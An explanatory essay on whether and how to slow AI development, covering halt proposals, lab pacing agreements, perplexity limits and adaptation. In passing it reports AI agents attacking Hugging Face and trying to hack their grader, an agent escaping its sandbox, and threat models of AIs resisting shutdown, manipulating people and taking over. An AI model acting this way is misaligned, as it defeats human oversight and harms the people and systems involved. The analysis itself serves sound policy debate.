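Bostrom made the worry more precise in 2019. As *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* explains, he pictured inventions as balls drawn from an urn. Most are white or grey, but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He set the threshold for devastation at the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

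His main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the passage in which the physicist Leo Szilard realises that anyone could build a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could hardly confiscate all the world's glass, and if even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, cities could not last. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology a civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it first develops much stronger policing and global government than the world has now.

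This differs from the argument about daily management, because a single invention may be enough to destroy civilization, however careful most people are. Bostrom also reached a different conclusion from Tanny's. He thought that stopping technology altogether was unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He favoured differential technological development, such as discouraging research into cheaper ways to enrich uranium. The hypothesis may be false, since nobody knows what remains to be invented. Even so, past survival is weak evidence of safety, because people destroyed by such an invention would not be around to report it.

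### The case for halting superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2025) argues that AI is already known to be this dangerous. It reasons that AI will keep improving past the human level and that systems able to complete long, difficult tasks will pursue goals persistently. Developers grow these systems through training and cannot reliably choose the goals that result. A system can pursue almost any goal better if it gains resources and prevents people from switching it off. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore have both the reason and the ability to push humanity aside.

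MIRI's argument also resembles Jake's point about lost room for error. Engineers make AI systems work by testing them and fixing what fails, but tests on a weak system may reveal little about a system strong enough to take control. The first serious failure might leave nobody able to fix it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon. They want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it can be done safely, which they think could take several generations. As a first step, they propose an "off switch", the legal and technical arrangements governments would need to shut down advanced AI projects quickly.

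Few experts share the 90% figure, but people can support a halt without accepting it. The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement gives no probability of disaster, so its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not have to agree on one.

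In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He began by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and the president of the United States could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. He put the risk of a takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a one-in-three chance that AI would be capable of overthrowing the government within a year if nobody slows down.

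Christiano asks for less than MIRI does. He wants labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China might steal a system midway through an intelligence explosion, and the labs could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He also gave a reason to act early. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano thinks an AI system trying to avoid a shutdown could recruit human allies and set governments, companies and the public against one another. Ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI or the government was to blame.

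These probabilities are judgements that nobody can check against a record of earlier superintelligences. But Christiano's case does not depend on extreme pessimism, because a 10% chance of losing control within a year is a hundred times the 0.1% in the calculation above.

### Whether limits would make people safer

Doug's reply to Jake, that knowledge may be the best way out of present dangers, has a more formal counterpart in a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Bostrom (2026) summarises in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the model, humanity is passing through a "time of perils", when people can already build weapons that might end civilisation but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth may raise the danger in each year and still improve the chance of survival, because it ends the dangerous period sooner. For example, humanity would have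 a 37% chance of surviving a century with a 1% yearly risk, but a 47% chance of surviving fifty years with a 1.5% yearly risk.

If risk behaves this way, slowing everything down could be a deadly mistake. The evidence from nuclear weapons is mixed. The world has far fewer of them than in the 1980s, but eighty years of growth have not removed the danger. The model also depends on the perilous period ending, which might not happen if powerful new technologies keep arriving. The model is a stronger argument against Tanny's ban on whole fields than against a halt to superintelligence alone, which would let medicine and most other research continue.

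People also often misjudge which knowledge is dangerous. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout caused deaths and a diplomatic crisis. Joy's essay, by contrast, overestimated a danger. He thought that a breakthrough towards molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody had built one by 2020. A regulator who had trusted him might have banned useful chemistry to prevent a danger that did not arrive. Such mistakes are a good reason to keep bans narrow and easy to reverse, but a weaker reason to ignore a danger that a technology's own developers describe.

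Critics also point to the record of censorship. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply to Joy from a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, places him in a "centuries-old procession of theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who attacked the pursuit of knowledge. That is guilt by association, but censorship has done real harm to science. The Soviet Union suppressed genetics from 1948 until the 1960s in favour of Trofim Lysenko's theories. Biologists lost their posts, some had already died in prison, and Soviet farming and medicine fell behind. The Soviet authorities acted for ideological reasons, however, and not from fear that genetics would cause mass destruction. Still, a body with the power to forbid research will sometimes use it to protect a doctrine or a friend, so outsiders need to be able to challenge any limits it sets today.

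### What delay costs

Bostrom's 2026 paper makes the most detailed case against waiting. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might learn to cure. Suppose people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would raise that average to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everybody at once, the launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

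The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, whereas most people who want a pause hope to launch later and more safely. Bostrom adds models in which safety research gradually lowers the risk. In these, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero when the initial risk is low. Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch, because waiting gains little, unless the risk is so high and so hard to reduce that never launching is best. Under many assumptions, the best policy is to develop the capability quickly and pause just before putting it into full use. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

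*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes the same trade-off, in which each year of waiting exposes people to other dangers but gives them time to make the launch safer. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a one-year delay saves lives overall when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A year of serious safety work could plausibly achieve that if the risk is near Christiano's 10%, but if the risk is below 1%, the delay would have to remove nearly all of it.

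This count covers only people alive today. Bostrom chose that restriction and left future generations for later work. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom concedes that he would not argue for this as the correct moral view. People also care about more than their own lifespan, including whether their children live happily and whether the world goes on. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the acceleration he sees in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent all of their lives and a delay of a few decades would prevent very few. But waiting would be a real loss for people who are old or gravely ill now, and advocates of a halt seldom say what they would tell these people.

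### Surveillance and a dominant power

Limits need enforcement, and for some technologies the enforcement would be frightening. Bostrom imagined a world in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones while AI programs watch for signs of an attack. He calculated that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its output. He also warned that such a system could protect a dictatorship from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never give up power.

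People often quote Bostrom's discussion of mass surveillance as a recommendation. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that he called it necessary only in a narrow case, where a biological technology is so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. He treated protection against black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, as a reason for surveillance that is stronger the more likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. He did not say whether surveillance is justified overall.

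The amount of surveillance that control requires depends on how many people could do the dangerous work. If people could do it at home, governments would have to monitor homes. Training the most advanced AI still takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so MIRI proposes to track the chips and confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites. That would intrude on companies far more than on private citizens. But a halt that lasted generations would, like other bans, have to cover more people as the necessary hardware became cheaper.

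Enforcement might also come from a single dominant power. Mitchell Porter told Tanny that MIRI had once hoped to use an early superintelligence to neutralise all other dangerous AI projects. In his account, a temporary world government would then monitor everything and sabotage any unapproved technology until people had worked out how to live safely with such machines. The plan relied on the same technology it was meant to slow down, so people would have to trust both the machine and whoever controlled it. Nobody could guarantee that a government with that much power would remain temporary. MIRI's 2025 proposal for an international ban avoids this danger but needs the agreement of rival states.

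### Whether "must" can answer "cannot"

Philosophers associate Immanuel Kant with the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If technological determinism were strictly true, Tanny's remark that control isn't optional would express despair and give nobody a reason to act. But even the founders of Mechanize accept that barriers can delay a technology, so sceptics can reasonably claim only that success is unlikely. "We must" is a relevant reply to that claim, because how much effort a slim chance deserves depends on what is at stake.

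High stakes are not enough by themselves, since people could use them to justify almost any measure with a tiny chance of preventing disaster. An attempt also has costs, and some of these arise only if it works. Suppose that an attempt to slow AI has a probability p of succeeding. If it succeeds, it prevents harm B but imposes a cost of delay D. If it fails, it may do some harm F. The attempt itself costs C in money and effort. It is worth making when

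p × (B − D) > C + (1 − p) × F.

Suppose there is a 10% risk of a disaster that would kill everyone, and an attempt at control has a 2% chance of halving that risk, with a one-year delay if it succeeds. With 8.3 billion people alive, success would save about 415 million lives on average, while the delay would lead to up to 62 million deaths, for a net gain of at least 353 million lives. Multiplying by the 2% chance of success gives about 7 million expected lives saved, which would justify a great deal of diplomacy and research. The deaths from delay do little to weaken the case, because the delay happens only if the attempt succeeds.

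The harm a failed attempt could do matters much more. If failure raised the risk of disaster by only a tenth of a percentage point, perhaps because careful labs stopped while careless ones carried on, it would cause about 8 million expected deaths, and the attempt would no longer be worth making. When the chance of success is small, people should therefore prefer attempts that do little damage if they fail. For example, a lab that offers to stop if its rivals also stop gives up very little if they refuse, whereas stopping alone may hand the lead to a rival.

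## The case for agreed speed limits on AI development

In 2026 several frontier labs moved towards offering to slow down if their rivals did. Their leaders want to keep building AI, unlike MIRI, but they also want to cap how fast it improves or attach conditions to each step, unlike the founders of Mechanize.

### From June to November 2026

In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. They thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society and alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) could keep up. Well-funded labs in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also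 have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark expected Anthropic to join in if such a system existed. They saw much less value in one lab pausing alone, because that would mainly change which lab was in the lead.

A public letter followed in July. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They requested the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, so people who disagreed about when to slow down could still sign. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that 1,134 lab staff signed. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, puts the number at about 1,337, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google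 and OpenAI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked and tried to break into the program that graded their performance. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

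Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle, and he wanted democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought the pause people called for in 2023 would have achieved little then, because studying the dangers of AI on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to learn from, and he believed an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

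In the same month, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its sandbox (a closed computing environment) and reached the internet. The company later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is direct evidence that a leading lab can choose to stop. But OpenAI was reacting to its own accident, which is easier than stopping before anything has gone wrong.

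By October the labs were discussing specific proposals. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained to his staff three proposals that the industry had considered. The newsletter predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to control the pace of AI development, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on how to do it.

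On 30 November both companies published longer statements. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

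In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first and people can build it safely. This position is hard to reconcile with his own company's June paper, unless he meant a pause that rivals would ignore.

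### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic also announced limits on itself. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, though Amodei acknowledged that he had earlier called for 60 days.

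The choice between a 14-day and a 60-day wait matters more as development gets faster. Suppose a lab needs 90 days to build a new model once the previous one starts helping. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 16%, and a 60-day wait by 67%. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, the shorter wait would reduce the pace to less than half, and the longer one to a seventh. Even if building took no time, a lab could produce only 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait and six with a 60-day wait. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, 26 generations would multiply capability by 67 million, and six by 64.

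A fixed wait is therefore a mild restriction now but would become a severe one during an intelligence explosion. It is incomplete because older models can keep helping during the wait, and so far it applies only to Anthropic.

### What a limit could apply to

Compute is the easiest thing to limit because chips are expensive physical objects that someone can count. But a fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result each year, then after three years the same amount of compute will train a model that would once have needed eight times as much. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also discusses having labs move chips from research on new capabilities to other work, but a lab could quickly move them back.

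A limit on capability, such as the one OpenAI proposed, avoids this weakness because it applies to what a model can do, however its developers achieved it. But such a limit requires a test that every lab accepts, and a test can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for.

Amodei's speed limits target the loop in which AI improves AI. They might require people to approve each major design decision, or bar the newest models from AI research altogether. Doctors and engineers could still use the same models. But at Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the code, someone would have to decide when Claude's help counts as designing AI.

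Finally, a limit can set a minimum time between steps, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does. An inspector needs little more than dates to check it. But by itself it does not restrict the size of each step, so a lab could respond by taking fewer, larger ones.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's candidate for measuring capability is perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If a text has N tokens and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position i, then

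perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i).

Suppose a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8. The average negative logarithm is ln 8, or about 2.08, so the perplexity is exp(ln 8), or 8. This is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A model that alternates between probabilities of 1/2 and 1/32 also scores 8, because the formula averages logarithms. A perfect predictor would score 1. Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

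Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure, perplexity, on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a vast body of text. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, since a good predictor can store the same text in fewer bits. In his view, surprising new abilities appear mainly when compression improves, so perplexity can serve as a general gauge even when nobody knows which abilities will come next. It also works regardless of how much of the development AI systems did.

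The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. In natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what those abilities will be. He also expects models to get better at noticing when people are testing them.

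Pachocki therefore wants labs to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is developing a successor to today's method of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But it can miss a lot of progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that on OpenAI's own graph, the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved rapidly up to GPT-6.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed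 most of it.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of data. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If he is right, a lab that chooses a limit is guessing which abilities would appear beyond it.

### Kaplan's objections

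Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned of three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

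| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, although o3 was the more capable model. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

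Kaplan also argued that labs can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning. He thought this "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns from rewards may learn to get a high score without doing what people wanted, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to break into their grader.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He fitted a line to data from 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval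 35% to 75%). If that ratio also holds for the leading labs' models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a cap led labs to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

Losses are also hard to compare between labs, because each lab currently measures loss on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, and the negative logarithms add up to 120 for both. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses are 1.2 and 0.8, and their perplexities are 3.3 and 2.2. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Labs could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters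 instead, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily produce a shared test.

Deliberate cheating would be harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text with a Z is infinite, and it would appear extremely weak. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss subtler ones. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

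Pachocki did not propose relying on perplexity alone, and these objections are strong reasons not to. oaoage reports that Anthropic intends to track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity cap, because it would slow progress somewhat and give labs a rule they could later extend. But they warn that further training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

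### Missing rules and mixed motives

OpenAI's plan lacks the parts that would make it binding. Constantin observes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that exceeded it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The nearest thing to a numerical limit is Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70, but he offered it as a forecast of new abilities, not as a rule for labs.

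The criticism applies less to Anthropic, which has named a waiting period and let in outside evaluators. But the company chose the period itself, making it less than a quarter as long as its chief executive had recommended, and it could change its mind. Voluntary promises also do little to provide reliable checks on rivals.

The firms that propose these limits also profit from the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the plan, which suggests that rival firms may be willing to cooperate, but also that they may expect to lose little by it.

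Who gains depends on the kind of limit. Stopping every lab at once would preserve the leader's lead, while a fixed ceiling on capability would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes an agreement easier to reach but gives outsiders good reason to examine its terms. Self-interest does not make a limit useless, and labs have sometimes acted to their own disadvantage. OpenAI gave up training time in September, and in November it showed competitors how its models were progressing. Still, a company with a stake in the result is a poor choice to set the limit or judge whether labs have complied.

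### Stockpiled chips and unused ideas

A slowdown may also lead to a jump in AI capabilities later. Labs that cannot train stronger models can still buy chips and look for better algorithms. This unused capacity is called an overhang, and a lab could use it all at once when the limit ends.

If a lab's stock of chips doubles every six months, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, its effective compute, which combines the two, grows eightfold a year. Suppose an agreement holds every model to today's level for two years, while chips and ideas keep accumulating. The table shows the effective compute available for the largest permitted model, with today's level as 1.

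| Months from now | No limit | Limit ends completely at month 24 | Limit rises 2.8-fold every six months from month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 64 | 64 | 2.8 |
| 36 | 512 | 512 | 23 |

If the limit ends all at once, developers go from 1 to 64 in a single step. They skip the intermediate models, in which they might have found problems while the problems were still small. This is a serious loss if Amodei is right that safety researchers need capable models to study. Yet models are never stronger than they would have been without the pause, and people gain two years of weaker models. If the limit rises gradually instead, each step is no larger than usual, and development stays 18 months behind where it would have been.

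The example probably exaggerates the overhang because it assumes that algorithms improve just as fast during the pause, even though labs would be using weaker AI models to improve them. Labs might also buy fewer chips if they expected the limit to last, although they could use many chips to serve customers in the meantime.

A larger danger is that the overhang could cause the agreement to collapse. After six months, a lab that cheats can train a model with 2.8 times the permitted effective compute, and after two years with 64 times. The longer everyone keeps to the limit, the more a lab gains by breaking it first. Unused algorithms are a particular risk because an idea is far easier to steal than a warehouse of chips. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict both the training of new models and research on better pretraining algorithms. That would leave fewer unused algorithms, but inspectors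 would have to monitor what researchers work on as well as what they train.

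## The case for adapting to the pace

Agreements to slow AI restrict the labs that build it. People who favour adaptation would rather focus on preventing harm when people use AI. They doubt that anyone can control development for long, since each year more groups can afford to build a model of a given ability. They also argue that most harm occurs only once people use a system. And a well-protected computer resists an attack even when the AI behind it comes from a lab that never signed an agreement.

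Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for societal resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. It describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested", so the case for adaptation rests mostly on reasoning and on experience with older technologies.

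### Defending the places where harm occurs

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained tools that people controlled. They distinguish inventing AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to use them, and they expect that slower work to take decades. Since they think benefits and risks come mainly from use, they worry less about the speed of invention.

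Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee into giving away a password. The criminal searches social media for a target, writes a convincing email and uses the stolen password. No single step looks malicious, and a request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. Limits on the model strict enough to stop criminals would also obstruct honest users. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whichever model wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want suppliers to screen orders for dangerous materials.

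They reject nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI. Many organisations have already published their code, data and training methods, so such limits would be hard to enforce. If the limits did work, many products would depend on a few models, and one flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up in the same Knight First Amendment Institute series, adds that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was feasible only because the weapons need enriched uranium.

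Most of the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor propose instead would be useful whatever AI turns out to be, such as protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, setting up early warning systems and shielding whistleblowers. But they also favour releasing open models, which anyone can download, and they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and prepare to change course, but that is a weak safeguard for open models because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

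They also expected organisations to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a badly behaved system would fail early and its owners would redesign it. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts against this, because OpenAI was still grading the agents when they attacked, which shows that harm can begin before anyone adopts a product. Even so, the most immediate protection was Hugging Face's own security, the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

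By November 2026 their emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they still think that human and organisational change will set the speed of its effects. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, including industry critics whose main remedy is to slow AI down. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, AI may discover drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years, so Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less reliable.

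A critic can reject the comparison with electricity and still support the policies. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects do not make AI similar to past inventions, but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up. Better defences therefore make sense even if the normal-technology view is wrong, but people could then no longer be confident of having decades to build them.

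### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for this approach. They compare it to climate policy, where governments can cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that still occurs.

In their scheme, harm follows a chain. Developers create a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can interrupt the last three steps. Suppose terrorists try to use AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance makes attempts rarer, and governments can achieve this by cooperating to find and prosecute attackers. Defence makes attempts less likely to succeed, and grid operators can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Remedy limits the damage if the power fails anyway, with the help of backup generators in hospitals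 and engineers who have rehearsed restarting the grid.

The effects of these measures multiply. If attackers make A attempts a year, each succeeds with probability s, and each success does damage L, the expected yearly damage is A × s × L. With 100 attempts, a 10% success rate and $1 billion of damage per success, that comes to $10 billion. Halving all three factors cuts this to an eighth, or $1.25 billion. But if cheaper AI then doubles the number of attempts every year, the damage returns to $10 billion after three years, so adaptation has to continue as the capability grows.

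Bernardi and colleagues describe this as a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out, and measuring the results. They warn that the cycle can be slow even when the danger is plain, as with smoking, where effective measures took decades.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, asks how much time defenders have. She argues that the frontier gets more expensive to reach, while any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with the attack, not the best one. Trying to keep that level of ability out of reach for ever would be like controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

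She calls the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it spreads widely an adaptation buffer. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can train the staff of water and power companies, build new capabilities into security software, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against whole families of viruses.

The length of a buffer depends on how fast the cost of a capability falls. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in six years. If AI sped up research so much that costs fell tenfold every six months, the same drop would take eighteen months. Both periods are upper limits,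 because theft or an open release of the model can end the buffer at once.

Toner suggests lengthening buffers from both ends, by delaying open releases for a limited time and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Forecasting also affects how much defenders would gain from a speed limit at the frontier. They can use every month of delay to prepare for a specific danger if testers have already identified it, but can make only general preparations for one that nobody has foreseen. Toner thought the warning was already clear for models that help novices produce known pathogens, so the buffer for that danger had begun when she wrote.

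### Building the defences first

Differential technological development goes further by aiming to build defences before the threats appear. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes a version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. His essay *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that people have to choose the right direction deliberately because the pursuit of profit will not automatically lead there. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him about the essay, it was praised both by people who wanted to speed up AI and by people who wanted to slow it down.

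Buterin has since become more explicit about what he opposes. Dobler (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin warnt* that he considers trying to slow AI hopeless and fears that safety will come to mean the supremacy of a few. One plan he opposes is "Plan C", in which safety-minded labs would gain a lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. He thinks this could create mistrust even among those labs, EconoTimes reports in *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). He would spread defensive capacity widely and give more people access to open models. A second article, *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), reports that he also proposes cryptographic checks and international oversight.

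But many tools help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds flaws in software helps the software's owner repair them and helps attackers exploit them. Whether the program counts as defensive depends largely on who has it first, so developers could give it to hospitals and banks some months before releasing it to everyone. Releasing it to everyone at once makes sense only where defenders can use it faster than attackers. Air filters and vaccines are safer investments because they are hard to use in an attack.

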